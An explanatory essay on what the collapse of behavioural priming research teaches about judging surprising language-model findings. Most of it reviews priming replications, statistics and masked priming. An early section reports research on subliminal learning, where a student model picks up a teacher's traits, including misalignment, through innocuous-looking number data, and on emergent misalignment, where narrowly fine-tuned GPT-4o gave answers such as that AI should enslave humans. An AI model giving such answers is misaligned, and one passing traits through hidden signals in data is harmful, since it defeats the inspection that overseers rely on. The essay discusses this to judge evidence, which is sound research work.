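# What the failure of priming research teaches about judging surprising findings on language models

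## Priming, hidden influence and how each is tested

Priming is a change in a response caused by an earlier, incidental stimulus, which psychologists call the prime. In semantic priming, people recognise a word such as "doctor" a fraction of a second sooner after a related word such as "nurse". Psychologists have reproduced this effect many times. Behavioural priming, also called social priming, is the much bolder claim that a subtle prime changes later complex behaviour, such as how fast people walk or how generous they are. It became famous in the 1990s and 2000s, but independent teams that repeated the experiments failed to reproduce most of its findings.

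Since 2025, researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems behave as people intend, have reported effects on language models that sound just as strange. In some of these reports, traits pass from one model to another through lists of numbers. Like claims about behavioural priming, these are claims of hidden influence, in which the person or model affected doesn't notice what changed their behaviour, or someone inspecting the input or training data can't see it. Psychologists have already argued at length about such claims, and some of the claims held up. Applying that experience to language models requires a few terms from both fields.

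### From quicker recognition to changed behaviour

The nurse and doctor come from an experiment that Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971) reported in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*. Twelve high-school students looked at two strings of letters at a time, one above the other, and pressed a "yes" key if both were real words. Some pairs were common associates, such as NURSE and DOCTOR or BREAD and BUTTER. Others recombined the same words into unrelated pairs, such as NURSE and BUTTER. The students took 940 milliseconds on average to accept an unrelated pair and 855 to accept a related one, a gain of 85 milliseconds, and eleven of the twelve gained more than 30. (The two words appeared together, so strictly speaking neither was an *earlier* stimulus. Later experiments usually show the prime first and the target word after it.)

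The usual explanation is spreading activation. Related concepts are strongly connected in memory, so seeing "nurse" partly activates "doctor", and the reader then needs less further stimulation to recognise it. This mechanism could be useful because related things tend to occur close together in the world. Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013) point out in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* that a bias towards expecting one after seeing the other may be rational.

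Behavioural priming needs a further step, which Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) set out in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*. Words about old age make the concept of old age more accessible, much as "nurse" does for "doctor". The theory adds that an accessible concept also affects action, through what its proponents call the perception-behaviour link. This is why psychologists in 1996 expected people to walk more slowly after reading words about old age. The theory depends on that link, and the nurse-doctor results are not evidence for it.

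Priming experiments also differ in what they hide from participants. Harris and colleagues repeated an experiment in which people first solved a word-search puzzle containing words such as *win*, *compete* and *succeed*, and then tackled further puzzles. The participants saw the primes, since they circled them with their own pens, but they were not supposed to notice the connection between the first puzzle and their later performance. The team questioned them afterwards and excluded three people who had worked it out. In masked priming, by contrast, the prime itself is hard or impossible to see, because it appears for some tens of milliseconds before a mask, such as a row of Xs, covers it. The term "subliminal", meaning below the threshold of perception, properly applies only to masked priming.

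An experimenter who uses a masked prime has to show that participants could not see it, while one who uses a visible prime has to show that participants did not guess its purpose. Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2014) describe the controversy over priming as a collision between cognitive and social psychology, two largely separate traditions, with claims about subliminal priming among the main points of dispute.

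### How psychologists measure an effect and check it

Meyer and Schvaneveldt used a within-subjects design, in which every student saw 24 related and 24 unrelated pairs. A student who is slow at everything is slow on both kinds, so the comparison removes that difference between people. Harris and colleagues used a between-subjects design, in which each participant sees only one condition. They gave one group the achievement words and another group neutral words such as *ranch* and *carpet*. Any difference due to the prime then has to stand out against the ordinary differences between people.

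Cohen's *d* expresses the size of an effect against exactly that background. It is the difference between the two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups, a measure of how widely individuals scatter around their group's mean:

*d* = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation within groups

The textbook chapter *Effect Sizes* uses height as an example. Young Dutch men are on average about 13 centimetres taller than young Dutch women, a *d* of about 2, so a randomly chosen man will be taller than a randomly chosen woman about 92% of the time. Effects in psychology are usually far smaller. The statistician Jacob Cohen, after whom the measure is named, called 0.5 a medium effect, one "likely to be visible to the naked eye of a careful observer" (quoted in Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019, *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*).

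A *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the prime does nothing and every other assumption behind the calculation holds. For the 85-millisecond result, it was below 0.001. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when *p* is 0.05 or less. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that one of the other assumptions is that nobody chose the result for presentation because its *p*-value was small. If somebody did, the reported *p*-value no longer gives the probability defined above.

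A 95% confidence interval gives a range of effect sizes that are reasonably compatible with the data. When its assumptions hold, the method for computing it produces intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time in the long run. This doesn't mean that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. Meyer and Schvaneveldt's figures imply an interval of roughly 43 to 127 milliseconds, so the students' advantage was clearly above zero, but its size remained rather uncertain because there were only twelve students.

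Trained people often get these definitions wrong. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians and teachers of methodology, and found misreadings in every group. A common mistake is to treat *p* as the probability that there is no effect, and so to conclude wrongly that a *p* of 0.04 makes a finding 96% certain.

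Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the true effect is a *d* of 0.5, a between-subjects experiment with 20 people per group will reach significance only about one time in three. Reaching 80% power takes 64 people per group, or close to 400 per group if *d* is 0.2. A null result from a small study is therefore weak evidence against an effect. Positive results from small studies are also less reassuring than they look, because of publication bias. Journals and authors prefer positive results, so the small studies that people get to read are the ones that happened to succeed.

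The remedy is to run the experiment again. A close replication follows the original method as exactly as possible to test whether that finding is credible. A conceptual replication deliberately changes the method to see whether the idea holds in a different setting. It can't replace a close replication, because defenders of the original can always blame a failure on the change, and the first finding may still have been a fluke even if the new study succeeds. An independent replication is done by a team that includes none of the original authors. Mac Giolla and colleagues agree with the view that a laboratory repeating its own result provides initial evidence, but only other people can verify it. Disputes over failed replications are often about moderators, which are conditions that change the size or direction of an effect.

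Preregistration deals with the selection problem that Greenland and colleagues raise. Before collecting data, researchers put their hypothesis, outcome measure and planned analysis in a dated public record, so that readers can later compare what the team did with what it planned. Some journals accept an article before any results exist and publish it whatever the results are, which also stops the journal from favoring positive findings.

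### The same questions for language models

A language model is a program that computes what text is likely to follow a given text. It does this using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are fixed by training. The text that a user or developer supplies is called the prompt, and it can include standing instructions, known as a system prompt. A prompt affects the answer that follows it but does not change the weights.

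Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a new, usually small, dataset. An algorithm compares the model's predictions with the text in the dataset and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Researchers with limited hardware often use a less demanding form, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The weights are stored in large tables. For a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning would adjust nearly 17 million numbers. LoRA builds its addition by multiplying two thin tables, one of 4,096 by *r* and the other of *r* by 4,096. The number *r* is the rank, and it determines how much the addition can express. At a rank of 8, LoRA trains only about 65,000 numbers for this table.

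Developers also train models, called students, on text produced by other models, called teachers. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that do not mention the trait. In one example, a teacher instructed to love owls generated number sequences, and a student trained on them came to name owls as its favourite animal. This effect, called subliminal learning, occurs only when the teacher and student start from the same model or from closely matched ones.

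Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples gives broadly harmful answers. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers with security flaws. The resulting model gave misaligned replies, such as that AI should enslave humans, to a set of selected questions about 20% of the time.

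Like priming experiments, experiments of this kind need a matched control, which here is a model trained or prompted in the same way except for the supposed cause. Betley and colleagues trained one control on secure code to test whether fine-tuning on any code would produce the harmful answers. They trained another on the same insecure code, but with requests in which the user openly asked for it, for instance for teaching purposes. Neither control showed similar misalignment. The second result is more informative because the code was identical and only the context differed.

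Chance affects results through the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in generating data or training a model. A run with one seed may show an effect that a run with another lacks. In the journal version of their work, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) tested each model for misalignment with eight questions and 200 answers to each. The resulting 1,600 answers from a single student model can only establish how that student behaves. In psychology's terms, a training run is closer to a participant than an answer is. Judging whether the same recipe would produce that behaviour again therefore requires separate training runs, and the study had five.

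To avoid grading thousands of answers by hand, researchers commonly use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers but can itself make mistakes. Zühlke, Kudenko and Nejdl (2026) compared automatic scoring with human annotation for *Out-of-context and out-of-scope* and found that neither simple text matching nor scoring by a language model was infallible. They recommend checking at least a sample by hand.

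### What "subliminal" means in each case

Subliminal priming and subliminal learning share a word but differ in whom the influence is hidden from. A masked prime is hidden from the person it acts on, while in subliminal learning the trait is hidden from people and filters that inspect the training data. The definition of subliminal learning doesn't depend on what, if anything, the model is aware of.

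Priming and subliminal learning also differ in how long their effects last. In the well-established cases, a prime affects a person only for a moment. Social psychologists have claimed longer effects, and Harris and colleagues cite a report that seeing an American flag shifted people's political views eight months later. Subliminal learning changes a model's weights, so its effect persists in every later conversation until someone trains the model again. To test whether this difference matters, Cloud and colleagues took the data that had strongly shifted the student models' preferences in training and put it in a model's prompt instead. They detected no change in the model's preferences.

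Zühlke and colleagues hid 200 short descriptions of fictitious assistants among some 50,000 training examples and found that models could later respond in the manner described. They liken this to a human priming experiment in which a drink's brand name, flashed too briefly to notice, made thirsty people more likely to choose that drink. But they concede that processing a text has no lasting effect on a model unless training updates the weights. This removes most of the likeness and, although the descriptions were well hidden, makes their experiment more like teaching than priming.

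The nearest counterpart of a prime is a cue in a prompt, an incidental phrase or detail that changes the answer despite being irrelevant to the question. Such effects are much easier to study in models than in people, because an experimenter can put the same question to the same model with and without the cue as often as needed, and nothing carries over between trials unless the experimenter leaves it in the prompt. For subliminal learning and emergent misalignment, the lessons from psychology are mostly about method, above all the habit of asking who has repeated a result and how many results went unreported.

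That habit takes time, and developers are already training models on the output of other models. If Cloud and colleagues are right, inspecting the data is not enough, and safety evaluations may have to trace where models and their training data came from. That work would be wasted if the effect later shrank to nothing, but skipping it would be a mistake if the effect held up. We therefore need to decide how far to believe a striking report of hidden influence, and what to do in the meantime.

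## How behavioural priming rose and failed

In 1996 Bargh, Chen and Burrows published *Automaticity of Social Behavior*, the article that made behavioural priming famous. In its best-known experiment, students at New York University made sentences from sets of scrambled words, using all but one word from each set. For half of the students, the sets included words connected with old age, such as *wrinkle*, *bingo* and *Florida*, while the other half got neutral words. As each student left along a corridor, an assistant with a stopwatch timed them over 9.75 metres. The students who had read the old-age words walked more slowly.

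Thirty students took part, and another thirty took part in a second study with essentially the same procedure. *Elderly Priming*, psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's August 2026 reanalysis of the research on old-age words in Replication Index, puts the two effects at *d* = 1.04 and 0.79. At a *d* of 1.04, a randomly chosen student from the neutral group would walk faster than a randomly chosen primed student about 77% of the time, which is a very large effect for a few words in a puzzle. When the team questioned 19 students afterwards, only one showed any awareness of the words' influence, so the team concluded that the influence was unconscious.

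Srull and Wyer had already used the puzzle in 1979 to change how people judged a stranger, and Bargh's team now claimed that it could change what people did. Other researchers eagerly took up the idea. O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report*, list some of the reported results: the word "cheetah" made people pick up a questionnaire faster, thinking of politicians made them long-winded, and thinking of superheroes made them more willing to volunteer.

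Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg reported professor priming in 1998. Participants who had imagined life as a professor scored 13 percentage points higher on a trivia quiz than those who had imagined life as a soccer hooligan. Money priming followed in 2006, when Vohs, Mead and Goode reported that reminders of money made people work harder at difficult tasks and made them less willing to help others (summarised in Shanks and Vadillo, 2021, *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*).

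### The corridor again, with infrared sensors

Results that didn't fit had appeared early. In 1998 Dijksterhuis and colleagues compared old-age primes with neutral ones in two studies and found effects on walking speed of only 0.25 and 0.29, neither of them significant. Their article instead emphasised a significant result, that participants who had also thought about one particular old person, the Dutch Queen Mother, walked *faster*. On Replication Index, Schimmack identified further studies of this kind, with effects of 0.23 in 2006 and −0.05 in 2008, which were also published as discoveries about when priming works. A 2011 study was a clear success, with a *d* of 0.70. A reader who counted only significant results would have seen a run of successes.

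Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, set out to repeat the walking experiment, and they had doubts about the original method. The assistant who timed the students had not known which words each student had read, but the 1996 article did not make clear whether the experimenter who handed out the puzzles knew. An experimenter who knows may behave differently without meaning to. Timing by hand can also introduce errors, which matter more when the differences are fractions of a second.

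Their first experiment, at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, had 120 students, twice as many as the two original studies combined. Two hidden infrared sensors, again 9.75 metres apart, timed the students. The team translated the old-age words into French and replaced some of them after asking 80 people which adjectives they associated with old age. The puzzles came in sealed envelopes so that the four experimenters, who had never heard of the original study, could not tell who was getting which version. The primed students took 6.27 seconds on average and the others 6.39, a tiny difference in the opposite direction to the original finding.

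With 60 people per group, the experiment had about a 99% chance of detecting an effect of 0.79, the smaller of the two effects Bargh reported, but less than a 60% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4. The result is therefore strong evidence against an effect as large as those reported in 1996, but much weaker evidence against a modest one.

In the second experiment, the team recruited ten experimenters and spent an hour persuading five of them that primed participants would walk slowly and the other five that they would walk fast. Each experimenter's first participant was secretly an accomplice who behaved as predicted. The experimenters then tested five real participants each, 50 in all, and this time they could see who was getting the old-age words. The team also asked them to time the walks with a stopwatch, on the pretext that the sensors were unreliable.

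| Experimenters expected | Timing | Old-age words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow walking | Sensors | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Slow walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Fast walking | Sensors | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
| Fast walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

The sensors registered a slowdown only in the group whose experimenters expected one. The stopwatches showed the same slowdown, but in the other group they showed a significant speed-up that had not happened. The experimenters' expectations therefore both changed how people walked and distorted the measurements. If the team had relied on stopwatches alone, they would have reported that old-age words can make people walk faster.

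This doesn't prove that expectations produced the 1996 result, and Bargh replied that his experimenter had not known who was in which group. The second experiment was also small, with about a dozen people in each cell of the table and only five experimenters for each expectation. Doyen and colleagues did not conclude that priming was an illusion. Primed participants did not speed up for experimenters who expected speed, so the team suggested that the words and the experimenter's behaviour had to encourage the same pace. They did show that the effect failed to appear when neither the experimenters nor the timing could bias the result in its favour.

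### Kahneman's letter

Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist and Nobel laureate, had given priming a prominent place in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Later in 2012 he sent Bargh and other leading priming researchers an email that soon circulated widely. He believed in the effects but worried about the field's reputation, and he warned of a "train wreck". He proposed that the researchers run rigorous replications themselves to show that the effects held. Schimmack calculates on Replication Index that only 400 participants, pooled across laboratories, would have given a 98% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.4.

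The priming researchers never organised the replications Kahneman had proposed. Bargh told a journalist that he didn't think anyone would believe him if he repeated the study. Doyen's group ran another replication to address his objections to the first, and it failed too. In 2017 Kahneman admitted that he had trusted the published record too much when he wrote *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

### Many laboratories, one protocol

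Others eventually did something close to what Kahneman had asked for, through registered replication reports. In these, many laboratories follow a single protocol that the organisers fix in advance, often with the original author's help, and the combined analysis includes the results from every eligible laboratory, whatever they show.

Dijksterhuis helped write the protocol for professor priming. He and his colleagues had already rerun the study twice and found a difference of only 2 to 3 points, which came entirely from the men. Forty laboratories then collected data, and 23 of them recruited enough men and women to enter the main analysis. Among their 4,493 participants, those who had imagined being professors scored 0.14 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval −0.71 to 1.00), or about one twenty-fifth of a question in a 30-question quiz. The earlier advantage among men did not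 reappear. Across all 40 laboratories and 6,454 participants, the difference was −0.02 points.

One exploratory analysis of these data supported the effect. O'Donnell and colleagues left out the participants, about two-thirds of the total, who suspected a link between the tasks or thought that the first had affected their performance in the second. The rest showed a difference of 2.3 points in the predicted direction, with an interval that excluded zero. But excluding participants in this way undid the random assignment on which the experiment depended. The analysis kept 39% of those who had imagined being hooligans and only 29% of those who had imagined being professors, so the two groups may have differed in ways unrelated to the prime. In the full set of 40 laboratories, the difference shrank to 1.2 points and its interval included zero.

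In *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)*, McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2018) repeated an older experiment on hostility. This should have been an easier test, because the prime only had to affect a judgement, not behaviour. Participants made sentences from scrambled words, and either 80% or 20% of the sentences described hostile acts, such as breaking someone's nose. They then read about a man who behaved ambiguously, for instance by insisting that a waitress replace all the silverware because it was dirty, and rated his hostility. They also rated the hostility of a list of ambiguous acts. In the 1979 study, the mostly hostile sentences had raised both ratings by about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That comparison had only eight people in each group, and Wyer has since said that the original statistics may contain an error.

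Across 22 laboratories and 5,610 participants, the hostile sentences raised the rating of the man by 0.08 points and lowered the rating of the acts by 0.08. The confidence interval for the first effect runs from 0.004 to 0.16, which just excludes zero, but even its upper end is about a twentieth of the original difference. The replication differed from the original in some respects. The original sentences were lost, so the team wrote new ones, and participants did the tasks in classrooms as part of a longer packet. Wyer, who vetted the protocol, had noted beforehand that this setting might matter.

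In another attempt, 29 laboratories each ran both a close replication and a conceptual one, reported in *A multi-site collaborative study of the hostile priming effect* (McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues, 2021). The close replication had 2,123 participants in total and gave a *d* of 0.09, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.22. The conceptual replication had 2,579 participants and gave a *d* of 0.05. Even if the true effect is 0.09, an experiment would need more than 1,900 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues advised other researchers to stop spending resources on methods of this kind.

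Money priming went the same way. Shanks and Vadillo cite a very large project in many laboratories that failed to reproduce it.

### Seventy replications and 351 studies

To check whether sceptics had picked only a few weak findings, Mac Giolla and colleagues collected every close replication of a social priming study that they could find. There were 70, covering 49 findings. The original studies had 63 participants on average and the replications had 434. The mean effect was a *d* of 0.72 in the original studies and 0.14 in the replications, and 66 of the 70 replications produced a smaller effect than the study they repeated.

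Whether an original author took part in the replication mattered more than any other factor they examined. Eighteen of the teams included at least one original author, and 12 of these found a significant effect in the original direction. None of the other 52 teams, which were independent, did. The independent teams tested 35 of the 49 findings and found an average effect of 0.002.

Mac Giolla and colleagues doubt that the original researchers succeeded more often because they have a skill that others lack, since more than 160 researchers worked on the independent replications. The 12 successful replications had a median of 60 participants, against 132 for the unsuccessful ones, and only one was preregistered. Luck and selection alone could have produced the gap between 12 successes in 18 replications and none in 52. Mac Giolla and colleagues also acknowledge that the replicated findings are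 not a random sample of priming research, because replicators may choose findings they already doubt. They conclude only that the burden of proof has moved back to those who say that social priming exists.

The main defence of behavioural priming draws on a much larger body of work. In *Priming Behavior* (2023), Dai, Yang and colleagues combined 351 studies that had a neutral control group and a behavioural outcome, and found a mean *d* of 0.37 (confidence interval 0.33 to 0.40). The effect was about the same whether the primes named a behaviour, such as *achieve*, or something broader, such as *God*. Even unpublished reports averaged 0.26. They concluded that priming is "a real psychological phenomenon".

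Only three of the 224 reports that Dai and colleagues collected mentioned preregistration, and the 13 effects in those three averaged 0.02. The team considers this too little evidence to decide anything. They note that most of the preregistered studies were replications, and that replicators make choices too. They add that failed replications may be easier to publish than successful ones, which would bias the record the other way. They are right that 13 effects are few, but the confidence interval for those effects runs from −0.20 to 0.24, below the overall average of 0.37. The concern about publication also hardly applies to a registered replication report, which includes its results whichever way they turn out.

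### Why a meta-analysis inherits bias

Dai and colleagues carried out a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into a weighted average. Chance errors, which are as likely to be too high as too low, tend to cancel out, so the average becomes more precise as the number of studies grows.

Selection biases every study in the same direction, so averaging the studies doesn't cancel their errors. If a prime does nothing and 400 small teams test it, about ten will find a significant effect in the predicted direction by chance. If only those ten publish, a meta-analyst will find ten studies that agree and calculate a substantial average effect, with a confidence interval far from zero. Adding ten more studies selected in the same way would narrow the interval without correcting the average.

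There is direct evidence that priming researchers left failures unpublished. The psychologist Matthew Lieberman mentioned in 2012 that several unpublished attempts to replicate the walking experiment had failed, including one in his own laboratory, as Schimmack recounts on Replication Index. Lodder and colleagues found in a meta-analysis of money priming, cited by Shanks and Vadillo, that 62% of ordinary studies had positive results but only 11% of preregistered ones did.

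Statisticians can try to correct for missing studies, but they have to make assumptions about which ones are missing. Dai and colleagues tried several corrections and got very different estimates. One method, which adjusts for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, lowered the average to 0.29. Another gave 0.27 when they assumed severe selection in favour of significant results in either direction, but 0.03 when they assumed severe selection in favour of significant positive results only.

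The authors prefer the two-directional assumption because their collection contains negative effects as well as positive ones. They also cite another method, under which the average stayed at 0.14 even if supportive results were 10,000 times as likely to be published as others. But a team that predicts slower walking and finds faster walking has not had a success, unless it can explain the result with a new theory. Selection for positive results is therefore a realistic possibility, and nobody can tell from the published studies alone how strong it was. Researchers may also have measured several outcomes and reported only the ones that worked, which the authors concede they could not examine.

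### What a prediction interval adds

Suppose, though, that the average of 0.37 is right. It still doesn't tell a researcher what to expect from the next experiment. The confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.40 describes only the uncertainty about the average. A prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect of a new study of the same general kind is likely to fall, and so it also has to take account of how much true effects differ between studies. When the average itself is known precisely, the interval is roughly

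mean ± 1.96 × √(variance of the true effects)

Dai and colleagues do not report a prediction interval, but their estimates are enough to calculate a rough one. They put the variance between samples at 0.030 and the variance between effects at 0.130, for a total of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The prediction interval is then about 0.37 ± 0.78. Taken at face value, nearly one true effect in five would go in the wrong direction.

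In Replication Index's *Priming*, also from August 2026, one of Schimmack's main complaints is the lack of a prediction interval. He argues that an average above zero doesn't show that any particular procedure works. In his own reanalysis, he asks what the research on old-age words alone would have shown a careful reader in 2012. He found 15 tests from 12 studies and corrected them for publication bias.

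| Studies | Mean *d* | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All priming studies in Dai and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.33 to 0.40 | about −0.4 to 1.15 |
| Old-age words up to 2012, Replication Index | 0.42 | −0.01 to 0.71 | −0.10 to 1.03 |
| Replications with an original author, Mac Giolla and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.58 | −0.24 to 1.05 |
| Independent replications, Mac Giolla and colleagues | 0.002 | −0.02 to 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.03 |

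The second row means that even an enormous new study of old-age words, with almost no sampling error, could have found anything from nothing at all to a huge effect. The failure in Brussels contradicted Bargh's own two studies, but it was perfectly compatible with the literature as a whole. Schimmack also shows how lucky those two studies would have to be. If the true effect is 0.42, a study of 30 people has about a 20% chance of reaching significance, and two in a row will do so only about 4% of the time. (His correction rests on few studies, and the unpublished failures would probably pull the average down further.)

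The last row of the table is the most informative because it shows that the results of the independent replications varied no more than they would by chance. If priming worked in some settings and not in others, the results should have varied more, with some clearly above zero. A few very large studies strongly influence this estimate of variation, so there could still be a real effect in one of the smaller studies. But if an unknown condition prevented the effect, it would have had to do so in practically all of the replications.

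### What each side still holds

Baumeister, Bushman and Tice (2023), who defend priming research, now accept in *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology* that priming has failed in more than a dozen projects involving many laboratories. They count one success in 17 attempts and don't trust it, because the prime was the word "consumers" and the study tested whether people would conserve water. Yet they refuse to dismiss hundreds of published findings and instead suspect problems with the replications. They argue that researchers testing their own theory take care to engage participants, whereas those contributing to a large joint project mainly want to collect the data, and that bored participants may not respond to a prime.

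This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it fits the main cases badly. Baumeister and colleagues cite replications that had to discard 20 to 40% of their data or more as signs of low engagement, but the professor and hostility projects each discarded about 13%. They also observe that replications did better when an experimenter stayed with the participants and interacted with them. In Doyen's first experiment, however, the experimenters stayed in the room throughout the task and the effect still didn't appear. The hypothesis would be much stronger if its supporters used it to design a replication that succeeded when independent researchers ran it.

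Dai and colleagues maintain that the effect is real and that differences in method, sample and historical setting may explain why some replications fail. Schimmack, a critic, accepts on Replication Index that some incidental cues may well influence behaviour, but says nobody has identified a procedure that reliably does so. He sees no point in debating the mechanism until someone does.

He also objects that most of this literature doesn't test the claim that made priming famous. Only 136 of the 856 effects in Dai and colleagues' main analysis came from primes too brief to see. The other 84% or so came from primes that people could see, and only 38% of all the effects came from studies that questioned participants step by step about what they had noticed. A visible cue may work because people realise what it suggests and act on it, which would not be surprising.

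## Which subliminal effects held up

People who see a prime may guess what the researchers expect and act on it. A masked prime should prevent this, but researchers have to show both that it affected behaviour and that participants did not see it. There is good evidence that masked primes affect behaviour, at least for small effects on quick decisions. Researchers still dispute whether the primes really went unseen. Most of the bolder claims about subliminal messages have either failed or turned out to involve smaller effects than first reported.

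### One trial with a masked number

In 1998 the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues published an experiment that became a model for later work. Participants looked at numbers on a screen and pressed one key if the number was larger than 5 and another if it was smaller. Dehaene (2009), in *L’inconscient cognitif et la profondeur des opérations subliminales*, gives the timing of a trial:

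| Step | Example | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | GMavBE | 71 ms |
| Prime | SIX | 43 ms |
| Mask | HgKLeM | 71 ms |
| Target | 9 | 200 ms |
| Key press | "larger" | about half a second after the target appears |

The prime and both masks together last less than a fifth of a second. Participants typically report seeing some letters and then the 9, but not SIX. The usual explanation is that the second mask replaces the prime before the brain has moved it from a brief sensory store to working memory.

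In this example the prime and target are congruent, because "larger" is the correct key for both 6 and 9. With ONE as the prime, they would be incongruent. Twelve participants each completed 512 trials, and they responded 24 milliseconds faster on average when the prime and target were congruent. Brain recordings also showed the prime's effect. *The neural bases of subliminal priming* (Dehaene, 2003) explains that the motor cortex first began to prepare the hand that would be correct for the prime, and the much stronger response to the target then overrode this preparation.

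### Effects that other researchers found again

Some of the best evidence that this effect is real comes from researchers who criticized how psychologists had interpreted it. In *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming*, Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues (2020) repeated the key-press part of the experiment with 24 people and found a difference of 12 milliseconds. In *Number processing outside awareness?*, Zerweck, Kao and colleagues (2021), from the same group at Tübingen, tested another 18 people and found a difference of 11 milliseconds. Both differences are about half the original figure, but the *p*-value was below 0.001 each time, and Zerweck and colleagues say there is "no doubt about the existence of number priming".

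It is less clear how much of the prime's meaning people process. The original experiment used only the numbers 1, 4, 6 and 9, and each served as both prime and target. Participants could therefore have learned to connect the shape of a 6 with a particular key without processing its numerical value. Abrams and Greenwald showed in 2000 that such shortcuts occur. Their participants sorted words as pleasant or unpleasant. After they had repeatedly classified SMUT and BILE as unpleasant, the masked prime SMILE also pushed them towards "unpleasant", evidently because they were responding to fragments of the word.

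Naccache and Dehaene addressed this objection in 2001 by adding the primes 2, 3, 7 and 8, which never appeared as targets. The new primes produced an effect of 10 milliseconds, compared with 22 for the familiar ones. This suggests that learned key presses explain some of the effect but not all of it. Dehaene cites other teams that also found priming with new numbers, as well as one unpublished failure. He also reports that priming disappeared when the prime and target came at a moment participants did not expect, so even a masked prime seems to work only if people are paying attention when it appears.

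Research on masked words had a more troubled history. In 1983 Anthony Marcel reported that masked words sped up the recognition of related words, and others soon published successful replications. But by the mid-1990s the field had some of the problems that later damaged behavioural priming. Greenwald, Draine and Abrams acknowledged in *Three Cognitive Markers of Unconscious Semantic Activation* (1996) that the reported effects were statistically weak, that published replications were rare and that many researchers had failed attempts they had not published.

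They solved this with a procedure that made the effect larger. Students at the University of Washington classified words as pleasant or unpleasant, or first names as male or female. Each of these targets followed a masked prime shown for 17, 33 or 50 milliseconds. The students had to respond within a "response window", initially 383 to 517 milliseconds after the target appeared. People normally need 550 to 650 milliseconds in such tasks even when they hurry, so the students made many mistakes. The prime's influence showed up as extra errors when its meaning conflicted with the target's, rather than as a small difference in speed.

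Greenwald and colleagues also varied the time between the start of the prime and the start of the target. Masked primes had a consistently strong effect only at 67 milliseconds, and the effect fell to a low level once the interval exceeded about 100 milliseconds. Visible primes still worked well at 400 milliseconds. Nearly all earlier studies of masked primes had used intervals of more than 250 milliseconds, which would explain why the effect was so hard to find. After a trial in which prime and target conflicted, visible primes had less influence on the next trial, as if people had learned to discount them, but masked primes worked just as well.

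*Mechanisms of Masked Priming* (Van den Bussche, Van den Noortgate and Reynvoet, 2009) is a meta-analysis of masked-priming studies from 1983 to 2006. The search identified 749 candidates, and some researchers supplied unpublished data on request. The meta-analysis found significant priming overall, even where learned key presses could not fully explain it, and more priming where participants could learn such shortcuts. A meta-analysis can be biased if its studies are, so the Tübingen replications are stronger evidence that the effect exists, while the meta-analysis is more useful for showing that number priming is not an isolated case.

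Visible semantic priming, in which people respond faster to a word after seeing a related one, is a benchmark for a robust effect. A recent project led by Erin Buchanan tested for it in 19 languages and found it again. But even a robust effect can be small. Harris and colleagues cite a reanalysis of one set of visible-priming data that found a *d* of only 0.06 relative to the differences between people. Researchers can detect such a small effect reliably because each participant completes many trials in every condition.

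### How researchers test whether a prime was unseen

The simplest way to test whether people consciously saw something is to ask them. In 1898 Boris Sidis showed people cards with letters or numbers from so far away that they said they couldn't make anything out. When he asked them to guess, they were right more often than expected by chance. But people may say they saw nothing because they are unsure, or because they saw only part of the stimulus and don't trust what they saw.

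Many researchers therefore prefer a forced-choice test, in which participants have to answer on every trial even if they feel they are guessing. In the number experiment, they might say whether the *prime* was larger or smaller than 5. Or they might do a detection task, and say whether there was a prime at all. Psychologists score the answers with a measure of sensitivity called *d′* ("d-prime"):

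*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is how often the participant says "larger" when the prime was larger than 5, and the false-alarm rate is how often they say it when the prime was smaller. The function *z* converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who says "larger" regardless of the prime has equal rates and a *d′* of zero. For someone who favours neither answer, a *d′* of 0.25 corresponds to about 55% correct answers and a *d′* of 1 to about 69%.

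Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2014), in *On the other side of the mirror*, list four conditions for a convincing test of awareness:

- It should take place at the same time as the behaviour it is supposed to explain, because people forget.
- It should ask about the information that could have influenced them. Someone who can't name a word may still have recognised that it was unpleasant.
- It should be at least as sensitive as the measure of the prime's effect.
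- Participants' ideas about what the experimenter wants should not affect the answers.

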